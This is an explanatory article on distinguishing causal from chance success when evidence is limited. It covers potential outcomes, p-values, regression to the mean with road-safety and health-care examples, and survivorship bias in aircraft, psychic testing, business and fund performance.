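# Telling causal success from chance success when evidence is limited

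## What does it mean to say that an intervention caused a success?

An intervention is anything people do deliberately to change an outcome, such as prescribing a drug, passing a law, training staff or adding a safeguard to a machine. When things go well afterwards, the people responsible usually credit the intervention. They may be right, but things might also have gone well without it, because outcomes vary from case to case and year to year for reasons nobody controls. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, which is hardest when the evidence is only a handful of trials.

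An intervention caused a success if the good outcome would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, without it. A chance success is a good outcome that follows an intervention but would have occurred anyway, through random variation. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or systems without the intervention. A success that soon follows an intervention with a plausible mechanism may still be due to chance. If a patient takes a pill on Monday and feels well on Thursday, the pill caused the success only if she would have felt worse on Thursday without it.

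### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(1) for a case's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for its outcome without it. The effect on that case is Y(1) − Y(0).

The idea comes from farming. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990; first published in Polish in 1923) describes a trial of crop varieties as a row of urns, one for each variety. Each urn holds one ball for each plot in the field, marked with the yield that variety would give on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others. Likewise, a farmer who sows a plot with one variety learns its yield there but can no longer learn what any other variety would have yielded.

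Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one and then sits a test. Only the score from the course the child took can be observed. Holland also insisted that an effect is relative to an alternative. "The course worked" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the comparison is with the standard course or with no arithmetic at all.

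He described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would have stayed as it was without the intervention. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch, because a dark room normally stays dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the same observation would be weak evidence. The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, using some units to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). Schools, patients and firms tend to change on their own, so most serious evaluation estimates average effects.

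### The ten-school example

Suppose a district tries a reading programme in ten schools for a year, and eight of them improve their reading scores. In an ordinary year, each school has an even chance of improving, independently of the others. Each school belongs to one of four kinds.

| With the programme | Without it | What the programme did | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Nothing (chance success) | Improvement |
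| Improves | Does not improve | Helped (causal success) | Improvement |
| Does not improve | Improves | Harmed | No improvement |
| Does not improve | Does not improve | Nothing | No improvement |

The eight improved schools are some mixture of chance successes and causal successes, and we can't tell which are which from their scores. About five of the ten schools would have improved in an ordinary year, so a natural guess is that the programme caused three more to improve, but it may have caused none.

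If the programme does nothing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns in which each of the ten schools either improves or doesn't. Exactly eight schools improve in 45 of these patterns, nine in 10, and all ten in 1. The probability that luck alone would produce at least eight improvements is therefore 56 out of 1,024, or about 5.5%. This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the intervention had no effect.

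The p-value of 5.5% was calculated by assuming that the programme is useless, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. People often make this mistake and conclude that the programme has a 94.5% chance of working. Similarly, a spade is certain to be black, but a black card has only a 50% chance of being a spade. Working out that 50% requires knowing how many clubs are in the pack, and working out the probability that the reading programme is useless requires knowing, among other things, how often programmes of this kind work. The p-value also doesn't measure how much the children gained, because a school that rose by half a point counts the same as a school that rose by twenty.

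The figure also depends on the assumptions about an ordinary year. If each school's usual chance of improving were 70%, eight or more would improve about 38% of the time without any intervention. If each school's chance were 50% but the schools all rose and fell together, say because the difficulty of a shared test varies from year to year, the probability that eight or more would improve would also be 50%.

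Chance can also hide a real effect. Testing Treatments' *Assessing the role that chance may have played in fair tests*, a chapter from a book on medical evidence, warns against both seeing a difference between treatments where none exists and missing a difference that does exist. Tow Center's *Accounting for Chance*, written for journalists, gives an example of the second error. Before a city introduced a 3 a.m. closing time, night-time assaults ranged from about 60 to 130 a quarter. A reader with only the first two quarters after the change would have seen numbers much like the previous year's and concluded that the rule didn't work. Later quarters showed that those two were at the high end of a new, lower range.

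### True effect, bias and random error

Any observed result has three parts:

observed result = true effect + bias + random error

Random error is luck, which pushes the result up in some trials and down in others. Bias is a systematic gap between the comparison someone makes and the counterfactual they need, and it pushes the result the same way every time. Holland showed that, when the effect is the same for every unit, the bias equals the average Y(0) of the treated units minus the average Y(0) of the untreated ones. This is how much better the treated units would have done than the untreated ones without the treatment. Suppose the ten schools had volunteered, and that volunteers, with their keener head teachers, improve 65% of the time with no programme while other schools improve 50% of the time. Comparing the two groups would then make a useless programme appear to raise the improvement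 rate by 15 percentage points.

The remedy begins with a control group, a set of comparable cases that do not get the intervention. The ten-school trial has none. It uses the even chance of improving instead, but that figure describes ordinary years, and this year may not have been ordinary. Control schools would have had the same year and the same test. But they help only to the extent that they are comparable, and an evaluator who picks them by hand can seldom be sure that they are.

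Drawing lots deals with the difficulty. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* opens its chapter on the subject with a challenge from the seventeenth-century physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who doubted the value of bloodletting. He proposed to divide the sick by lot, treat his half without it, leave the other half to his opponents, and then "see how many Funerals both of us shall have", as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) quotes him. A lottery takes no account of how anyone would fare with or without treatment. Treatment is therefore independent of both Y(0) and Y(1), and under that condition, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) sets out, the plain difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. (The result also requires that one unit's treatment does not affect another's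 outcome.)

An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the ways the lots might have fallen. In any one draw, the stronger schools may land in the same group. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) warns that groups are often unbalanced in a single randomised trial and that the estimate can then be well away from the truth. The warning is fair, but an imbalance that comes from a lottery is random error, whose size evaluators can estimate.

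That size is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For a difference between two group averages the usual formula is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of outcomes within each group and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases. Quadrupling the number of cases halves it. Splawa-Neyman's own formula contained one more quantity, the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, which nobody can estimate directly because nobody sees both yields. He advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepting that the error might come out too large.

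Suppose the district now tests the reading programme against a proper control group. It draws lots among twenty schools to choose ten for the programme. Eight of those ten improve, as do five of the ten control schools. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 20. If the programme did nothing, the same thirteen schools would have improved whichever way the lots fell, and the lottery would have put eight or more of them in the programme group about 17% of the time. This evidence looks weaker than the earlier 5.5% because that calculation treated the 50% rate as known exactly, while ten control schools give only a rough estimate of it. However, the result no longer depends on the year having been ordinary. With a hundred schools in each group and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 6 points and luck would be a poor explanation for the difference.

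### Confounding and local effects

Confounding occurs when something else that affects the outcome changes along with the intervention. Suppose the district also hired reading assistants for the ten schools that autumn. Eight schools improve, the improvement is no accident, and the programme may deserve none of the credit. A larger trial is no cure. Run the programme in a hundred schools and most of the luck averages out, but if all hundred also have new assistants, the district ends up with a very precise estimate of the wrong thing. It needs control schools that got the assistants and not the programme. (Schools that a district picks after an unusually bad year raise a related difficulty, since many of them would have recovered anyway.)

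When an effect is local, the programme did cause the success, and the mistake is to expect the same result elsewhere. External validity is how well a causal finding carries over to other people, places, versions of the treatment and measures of success. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that neither randomised experiments nor observational studies can guarantee it. Findings fail to carry over mostly because effects differ from case to case.

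*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives the error, under a simple linear model, as the product of how strongly an overlooked factor changes the effect and how much that factor's distribution differs between the trial and the target population. Suppose the programme raises a school's chance of improving by 30 points where there is a trained librarian and does nothing elsewhere. If 80% of the trial schools have a librarian, the average effect in the trial is 24 points. If only 30% of schools nationally have one, the national effect is 9 points. The error is 30 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 15 points, and a flawless trial would not have reduced it. The error would be zero if librarians made no difference or were equally common in both places.

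### Outcome bias

People also misread results even when they have all the relevant facts. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome when that outcome adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the standard demonstration that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when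 the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still rated the decisions higher when they succeeded.

The students may have suspected that a physician knows more than a short description can convey. Baron and Hershey addressed this worry in a later experiment with card decks, in which 111 students on a decision-making course said how willing they were to let a classmate choose for them. In one version, the classmate draws a winning red card from a deck of unknown composition, switches to an ordinary deck that is half red, and wins again. The switch is a poor choice, because the red card is a reason to stay with the unknown deck. In another version, the classmate draws a losing black card, sensibly switches to the ordinary deck, and loses again. After the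 two wins, 13 students became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

The main finding, which came from only twenty students, has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The size of this gap is hard to compare with the original because the design changed. Since no group rated the decision without hearing an outcome, the data also don't show how much of the gap is extra credit for success and how much is extra blame for failure. Most participants thought that the outcome should count, so they were not violating their own standards, but the gap was still 0.75 among the 44 who said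 that it should not.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint of a bad decision. And someone who draws a card from a deck learns a little about the deck, unless they already know it is an ordinary one. Similarly, a school board that adopts a new, untested reading programme everywhere and then sees scores rise has learnt something about the programme, but very little about whether it was wise to adopt it untested.

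## Why do things improve after an intervention that did nothing?

Interventions often start when things are unusually bad. Road authorities put cameras where crashes have been frequent, patients go to the doctor when they feel worst, and districts pick schools after a bad year. Many of these cases would have improved anyway. The main statistical reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme measurement to be closer to average when measured again.

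### How regression to the mean works

Any measurement combines a lasting part with a chance part. A school's reading score depends on its pupils and teachers, who change slowly, and also on which children happened to be ill on the day of the test. Suppose a district picks the schools with the lowest scores. Some are weak schools, and others are middling schools that made the list only because they had bad luck. As a group, the chosen schools therefore had worse luck than average. Next year luck is as likely to help them as to hurt them, so their average score rises. It stays below the average for all schools because some of them really are weak.

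The size of the rise depends on the correlation between the two measurements. When both have the same mean and the same spread,

expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

If the mean is 100 and the correlation is 0.6, schools that scored 80 should average 100 + 0.6 × (80 − 100) = 88 the next year, a gain of eight points without any intervention. Schools that scored 120 should fall to 112. The shift toward the mean grows as the correlation falls, from no change at a correlation of 1 to a full return to 100 at a correlation of 0.

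The formula holds when the average second score is a straight-line function of the first, as when the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the district selected on the first score alone. If the two scores have different standard deviations, the multiplier is the correlation times the second standard deviation divided by the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example with heights. Parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children. The correlation is 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7. Parents who are 2 inches (one standard deviation) above average have children who average 1.4 inches (half a standard deviation) above it.

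The standard formula for regression to the mean assumes normally distributed data and can be badly wrong when the data are skewed. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) examined 118 people in the control group of a health-coaching study, who took the same health survey twice, three months apart. The 34 with the lowest physical-health scores gained 8.3 points without any coaching. The formula predicted a gain of only 3.4, so an evaluator who relied on it would have attributed the other 4.9 points to a programme that did nothing.

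*Scientific Misunderstanding* raises the more basic objection that saying scores changed "because of regression" explains nothing, and that the prediction depends on whose mean one uses. The same male student should gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all students or only with men. The objection is fair, since regression to the mean is what happens on average when luck doesn't repeat itself, and the forecast is only as good as the choice of group. A busy junction with seven crashes should drift toward the average for busy junctions, which may be well above the average for all junctions.

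### A hundred road sites

Suppose a hundred equally dangerous road sites each average three crashes a year. Actual counts vary around three by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, about eight of the hundred sites will have six or more crashes in a given year, and those eight will average 6.6.

The road authority treats these eight with a measure that does nothing, such as painting the signposts a different shade of grey. The next year they average three crashes, like every other site. The authority's before-and-after chart shows that crashes at the treated sites have dropped by about 55%. The sites that had no crashes in the first year have also moved to an average of three, but nobody has charted that increase.

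The sites in this example regress all the way to the mean because they don't differ in any lasting way, so the correlation between one year's crash counts and the next year's is zero. If lasting differences accounted for half of the variation in crash counts, as they might at real sites, the correlation would be 0.5. Sites with seven crashes would then average 3 + 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 5 the next year, a fall of 29% even if the intervention did nothing.

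People readily find a cause for such changes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described Israeli flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually flew worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre and better after a scolding for a bad one. The instructors concluded that scolding works and praise doesn't. But an excellent manoeuvre is partly good luck and a terrible one is partly bad luck, so the next attempt would usually have been more ordinary whatever the instructor said. (Choosing the best performer out of several interventions flatters the winner in the same way.)

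### The Camden hotspotting programme

Regression to the mean is large in health care spending because a few very sick people account for much of the cost, and they are rarely the same people for long. Linden reports average costs for people with one of three chronic illnesses over two years when no programme for those illnesses was running. The most expensive fifth cost between $20,000 and $27,000 each in the first year, depending on the illness, and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. A programme that enrolled the most expensive fifth after the first year would have appeared to save more than half of their costs.

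The Camden Coalition, a health-care organisation in Camden, New Jersey, ran the best-known programme of this type. Its staff used hospital records to find patients with repeated admissions and complex needs, a practice called hotspotting. After these patients went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, took them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The early evidence included a before-and-after comparison of health spending for just 36 participants. The national press covered the programme, and federal money helped spread versions of it to other cities.

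Camden Coalition's *Healthcare hotspotting* describes how the organisation then worked with Amy Finkelstein and other researchers on a randomised trial from 2014 to 2017. They enrolled 800 hospital patients who had each had at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months, and randomly chose who would get the programme. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a readmission rate 6 percentage points lower with the programme to one nearly 8 points higher. A small benefit remains possible, but not one as large as the 15% to 45% reductions that trials of similar programmes had found among older patients.

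Without the control group, the programme would have looked highly successful. The share of programme patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But admissions fell in much the same way among the control patients. Both groups had enrolled when their admissions were near a peak. On average, patients had 1.75 admissions in the six months before the hospital stay at which they enrolled, against 0.74 in the six months before that. An evaluator using the period twelve to eighteen months before enrolment as the baseline would have found that the share of programme patients with an admission rose by 29 points.

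Staff made an average of 7.6 home visits per patient, so poor take-up doesn't obviously explain the result. But visits were often late, and only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's visit within seven, as the programme intended. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for the Coalition, reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more. This is weaker evidence than the main result. The lottery made the two arms comparable, but patients who keep appointments may differ from those who don't in ways that also keep them out of hospital.

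Helping people at their lowest point can still work. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, discusses the Camden result in its explainer *Regression to the mean*, alongside a trial of free healthy food for patients with diabetes in which blood sugar improved about equally in the treatment and control groups. But the explainer also cites 96 randomised evaluations in which tutoring consistently improved learning. Tutors often work with children who have fallen behind, so a before-and-after comparison would have combined regression to the mean with the real effect of tutoring.

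### Speed cameras and Hauer's correction

Road engineers faced this problem decades earlier because they choose which sites to treat by their crash records. Hauer (1980), in *Bias-by-selection*, pointed out that crashes at sites chosen this way will fall on average even if the measure has no effect, and derived a simple method for estimating the bias.

The method forecasts next year's crashes at the sites that had *k* or more this year by counting this year's crashes at the sites that had *k* + 1 or more. In the example of the hundred sites, the sites with seven or more crashes had about 25 crashes between them. The eight sites with six or more should therefore have about 25 the next year, or about three each, which matches the example. The method works because, under the Poisson distribution, *j* times the probability of *j* crashes at a site with true rate *m* equals *m* times the probability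 of *j* − 1. Adding this up over all the counts from *k* + 1 upwards gives the forecast without anyone needing to know the true rate of any site.

The rule also predicts well on real roads. In Ontario, 142 one-kilometre sections of highway each had seven or more accidents in one year, 1,264 in total. The rule forecast 830 for the next year, and there were 907. Anyone who had applied a useless measure to those sections could have claimed that it cut accidents by 28%.

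Most careful evaluations now use empirical Bayes, which Persaud (2018), in *Before–After Evaluations*, calls the gold standard. The evaluator first predicts how many crashes a site should have had, given its road type and traffic, using a model fitted to other sites. The estimate of the site's underlying level is then a weighted average:

estimate = α × predicted crashes + (1 − α) × observed crashes

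with α = 1/(1 + predicted crashes/K). The number K is larger when sites of the same type and traffic are more alike, and a larger K puts more weight on the prediction. Suppose K is 1.9, the model predicts 6 crashes over three years and the site had 12. Then α is 0.24 and the estimate is 10.6, so the evaluator compares later crashes with 10.6 instead of 12. This is the regression formula again, with 1 − α in place of the correlation. For rare events α is larger. If the model predicts 1 serious crash and the site had 3, the estimate with the same K is only 1.7, and over 40% of the recorded total disappears before the camera has done anything.

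Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, applied this method to 62 fixed speed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. They used national accident totals to allow for the general trend. They divided the changes within 500 metres of the cameras as follows:

| Source of the change | Fatal and serious accidents | All injury accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | −18% | −5% |
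| General trend | −5% | +4% |
| Cameras | −11% | −25% |
| Observed change | −34% | −26% |

The 34% fall in fatal and serious accidents was about three times the estimated effect of the cameras. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise, so the data can't show whether cameras are less effective at preventing serious accidents than minor ones. The effect on all injury accidents, a 25% fall, is much clearer. However, about 5 percentage points of that fall came from drivers switching to other routes, and some of their accidents may have moved with them.

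Researchers led by Dan Graham of Imperial College London reached a similar answer by comparing 771 speed camera sites with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network. They estimated that cameras cut collisions by 30%, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017).

The share of a fall that is due to regression varies a lot from place to place. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) contains a Newcastle University evaluation of mobile cameras at 49 sites. Casualties fell from 339 in the five years before the cameras to 209 in the five years after, and the evaluators attributed about 120 of that 130 reduction to the cameras. At 56 sites in the Northumbria police area, the same research group had found a raw fall of 32% and attributed only 7% to the cameras. The long baseline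 in North Yorkshire probably helps to explain why regression was so small there. But the evaluators also built their prediction model from earlier years at the camera sites themselves, instead of the usual separate sites that never had cameras. If the camera sites already had unusually bad records in those years, the model would predict too many crashes and the correction for regression would be too small. Persaud notes that more research is needed on how to choose the reference group.

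### Natural recovery and background trends

Regression to the mean can occur even if nothing but the cases' luck has changed. In natural recovery, the cases really get better, but not because of the intervention. Colds clear up, sprained ankles heal, and a firm that lost its best salesperson eventually hires another. *Regression toward the mean* gives the example of rehabilitation programmes. Evaluators often judge these by whether patients can return to work, and typically treat any recovery as an effect of the treatment. Both processes may have contributed to the Camden patients' improvement, since staff recruited them during a hospital stay. The trial did not need to separate the two, because both also affected the control group.

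A background trend affects all cases, including those that nobody selected. Serious road accidents in Britain declined for years before and after most cameras went up, so people could have credited almost any road measure of that period with some of the decline. Trends can also hide a success. Mountain and colleagues found that the trend in all injury accidents was slightly upward over the periods they studied, so ignoring it would have made the cameras look a little less effective.

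### Remedies and where they fail

The best remedy is a control group selected in the same way as the treated group, ideally by drawing lots among cases that have already qualified. Regression, recovery and trend then affect both groups equally on average. Road authorities have often avoided using such control groups because it means leaving dangerous sites untreated. J-PAL points out that people in either group may also change their behaviour because they have been measured or are in a study. The trial then shows only what the programme adds to that change.

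When evaluators can't assign treatment at random, they often look for untreated cases with the same starting score. This fails if the two groups come from populations with different means. Suppose treated junctions come from a population that averages five crashes a year, control junctions come from one that averages three, and the evaluator matches junctions that had seven. If the correlation between one year's crashes and the next year's is 0.5 in both populations, the treated junctions will average six the next year and the controls five. A useless treatment will then appear to cause one extra crash per junction. Evaluators can reduce this bias by matching on several earlier measurements and on lasting characteristics such as traffic. They can also compare cases just above and just below the cutoff for treatment, as Linden recommends when randomising is impossible, but this estimates the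 effect only for cases near the cutoff.

Another remedy is to select on the average of several baseline measurements, since good and bad luck partly cancel. If the correlation between single years is 0.5, a group chosen on one year's figures moves halfway back to the mean, while a group chosen on a three-year average moves a quarter of the way. Extending the baseline further reduces the problem only slowly. On rural roads in Israel, sections with at least one accident a year had 40% fewer accidents in the year after a one-year baseline, and still had 14% fewer after a six-year baseline. Long baselines also become outdated, because a junction may have had a different layout and half the traffic six years ago.

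The evaluator can also select cases on one measurement and use a later one as the baseline. The road authority picks its eight worst sites on the first year's crashes, waits a year, and uses the second year as the baseline. In the example, the sites average three crashes in both the second and third years, so the useless measure gets no credit. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a newer trial of care for heavy users of health services, includes a waiting period of two to eight months before the intervention begins, partly so that researchers can watch costs regress. But people then wait for help they may need. Waiting also fails if bad luck lasts longer than the gap between the measurements, as when an illness drags on for months, and it doesn't correct for a trend. And if officials look at the second year's figures and drop the sites that have improved, they have selected on the baseline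 again, and the remaining sites will tend to improve whatever the authority does.

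## What goes wrong when only the successes are visible?

In many fields, failures disappear before anyone counts them. Firms close, patients stop coming to the clinic, and schools that gave up on a reading programme don't appear in the publisher's brochure. The resulting distortion is called survivorship bias. A road authority that treats its worst junctions, by contrast, can still count the crashes there afterwards.

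Suppose 100 schools buy a useless reading programme. Each year half of the schools using it improve by luck, and the rest drop it. After three years about 12 schools are left, and the publisher can truthfully claim that every school still using the programme has improved three years running.

Survivorship bias is one kind of selection effect, the wider term for any distortion that arises because the way cases came to be seen depends on how they turned out. Online reviews come mostly from delighted customers and furious ones. That is a selection effect, but not survivorship bias, because the failures are there to read, often at length. Survivorship bias removes the failures in particular, so it usually flatters whatever the survivors did. It is also harder to correct, since the missing records may no longer exist. (In the extreme case, a catastrophe leaves nobody to record it.)

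### Wald's aircraft

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, worked out how to judge aircraft's vulnerability from the damage to those that returned. In the popular version of the story, officers wanted to put armour where the returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to put it where the planes had no holes. His memoranda are more technical and contain methods for calculating what happened to the planes that nobody could inspect.

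In one of his examples, 400 planes set out and 20 fail to return. Of the 380 that come back, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Let q be the probability that a plane survives any one hit. Only a fraction q of the planes due to take one hit came back to show it, and only q² of those due to take two. The 32 planes with one hit therefore stand for 32/q planes, the 20 with two hits stand for 20/q², and so on. If enemy fire brought down every missing plane, it hit 80 planes in all, the 20 that were lost and the 60 that returned with holes. So

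32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

which gives q ≈ 0.85.

The same reasoning works for parts of the plane. Suppose the engines make up 25% of the area exposed to fire, and so take about 25% of the hits, but only 15% of the holes in returning planes are in the engines. The probability of surviving an engine hit is then 0.85 × 15/25 = 0.51, compared with 0.96 for a hit elsewhere, so the armour should go on the engines.

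This works only because Wald knew how many planes had set out and could work out where the hits should have fallen from how much of each part was exposed. Without knowing where hits should have fallen, a shortage of holes in the engines could equally mean that gunners seldom hit them.

### Rhine's psychics and the forecast letters

Joseph Banks Rhine, an American parapsychologist, looked for extrasensory perception by asking people to guess cards marked with one of five symbols. He tested hundreds of people and believed that a few had the ability, because their scores were unlikely to come from guessing alone. Critics objected that his calculations left out the people he had rejected at earlier stages for scoring badly.

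A person guessing 25 cards, with a one-in-five chance of getting each right, gets five right on average and has about a 1.7% chance of getting ten or more. Among 500 people, about nine will score that high by luck. A write-up of those nine alone would look like overwhelming evidence of real ability. A fair test would discard the scores used to select them and test them again. If they were only lucky, their new scores would average five.

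Failures can go unreported without anyone hiding them. The science writer Martin Gardner imagined a hundred psychology professors who each test a subject at home. Those who get poor results lose interest. If half give up after each session, one or two are left after six sessions, each with a subject who has scored well every time. They write enthusiastic papers without knowing about the other professors.

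Unpublished research has the same effect. If twenty teams test a useless intervention and each has a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds. If journals print only successes, readers see one promising trial instead of one success in twenty. Statisticians can adjust for the number of tests, but *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2017) points out that these corrections depend on researchers reporting every test, and nothing makes them do so. The paper instead looks for published stock-market patterns in company accounts going back to 1918.

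A swindler can also produce a perfect record on purpose. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who got the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. She calculates that a guesser had one chance in 1,024 of doing this, which would be true if he had written only to her. But the scheme was certain to give somebody ten correct forecasts, and the eleventh has only a 50% chance of being right.

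### Why risky practices look good among surviving firms

Managers learn by watching other organisations, and the ones they can watch are mostly those that survived. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this makes risky practices look better than they are. A risky practice leads some firms to very good results and others to very bad ones, but the firms with very bad results tend to fail, so managers mostly see the ones that did well.

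Suppose a thousand firms start out, half of them bold and half cautious.

| | Bold firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 500 |
| Became stars | 100 | 25 |
| Survived as ordinary firms | 0 | 450 |
| Vanished | 400 | 25 |

A researcher who studies the 125 stars finds that four fifths of them were bold. A more careful researcher adds a comparison group of ordinary surviving firms and finds no bold ones among them. This researcher becomes even more confident that boldness leads to success, because every bold survivor is a star, compared with about 5% of the cautious survivors. To see that boldness usually ruined the company, both researchers would need data on the firms that vanished, 94% of which were bold.

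The researcher is partly right, because bold firms in this example were four times as likely as cautious ones to become stars. But they were also sixteen times as likely to vanish, so whether the gamble was worth taking depends on the value of each outcome. If a star is worth $60 million, an ordinary firm $10 million and a vanished firm nothing, bold and cautious firms are both worth $12 million on average. Among survivors, however, the bold firms average $60 million and the cautious ones less than $13 million. This illustrates Denrell's central claim that a practice unrelated to performance among all firms can appear to improve it among the survivors. He expected the bias to favour unreliable practices over reliable ones, and concentrating resources over spreading them.

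According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as persistent despite failure and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that anyone who wanted to fail spectacularly would need the same qualities. A founder who gives up early or can't raise money loses much less on a bad idea.

### How long must a firm excel?

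Even a study that included every failed firm could mistake luck for excellence, because among many thousands of firms, some will have long winning records by chance. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) worked out what record a US company would need before luck became an implausible explanation.

A firm that does well one year tends to do well the next, so Henderson, Raynor and their colleagues could not treat each year as a fresh toss of a coin. Henderson and Raynor (2009) explained an earlier version of the method in Ivey Business Journal. The team ranked firms each year from 1966 to 2006 by return on assets, which is profit relative to the assets a firm uses, after adjusting for factors such as industry and size. They then divided the ranking into tenths and counted how often firms moved from each tenth to every other. A firm in the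 top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the next year. Finally, they simulated the history of more than 17,000 firms a thousand times, moving each firm at random according to these probabilities. No simulated firm has lasting superiority, so the simulations show how many impressive records to expect without it.

*Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009), which quotes a press release on the research, reports that of 856 firms with 11 years of data, 45 reached the top tenth in at least five years. Luck alone produced 37 such firms in the simulations, so it could account for about 82% of the 45. If each year's result had been independent of the others, luck would have produced only about two. To reduce the share of lucky firms to about 10%, a researcher would have to choose only firms that outranked 99.8% of all others over the same span, and 150 of more than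 20,000 did. In the *Ivey* version, a firm with ten years of data had to be in the top tenth every year, while a firm with 41 years of data had to be there in 15 of them. The drug company Merck was in the top tenth in 22 years.

The 2012 paper used a finer ranking, data from 1965 to 2008, and a second performance measure, based on market value. It found more lasting high performers than chance would produce, so some firms do have an advantage. But lucky firms were still common enough to fool many observers.

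Bestselling business books seem to have presented lucky firms as examples to follow. Of 228 firms held up as models in 11 studies of success, only 30 met the 10% standard in the *Ivey* analysis, and none of those came from *Good to Great*, one of the best-known such books. Henderson and Raynor acknowledge that falling short doesn't prove a firm was merely lucky. The test may also be too strict, because the simulation's probabilities came from real firms, some of which had lasting advantages. This makes the supposedly lucky firms more persistent than luck alone would.

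Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method and firms from 93 countries. They tested the 37,014 firms with at least five years of data. If each year counted as independent evidence, 1,076 firms looked clearly superior. They then replaced each firm's number of years, n, with an effective number:

effective years = n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

where φ is the correlation between one year's performance and the next. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty years count as ten. This cut the number of superior firms to 262. Nine popular business books had used 209 of the tested firms as case studies, some of them as bad examples, and only 9 of the 209 were among the clearly superior ones. Polson and Scott concede that leaving out firms with shorter histories may introduce some survivorship bias of its own.

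A run of success too long to be explained by luck alone still doesn't prove that a firm is well managed. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, distinguish a firm's capabilities from cumulative advantage, in which one success makes the next more likely. A firm that gets ahead by luck may attract better staff and cheaper loans, which then keep it ahead. Because these advantages cause its later success, copying its management style would not reproduce that success.

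### Luck and skill among mutual funds

Fund companies often close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, so the funds on sale today have a better average record than all the funds that investors once bought. In a 1996 study, Elton, Gruber and Blake avoided this problem by following every US fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. They estimated that looking only at survivors made average performance seem about 0.9 percentage points a year better than it was.

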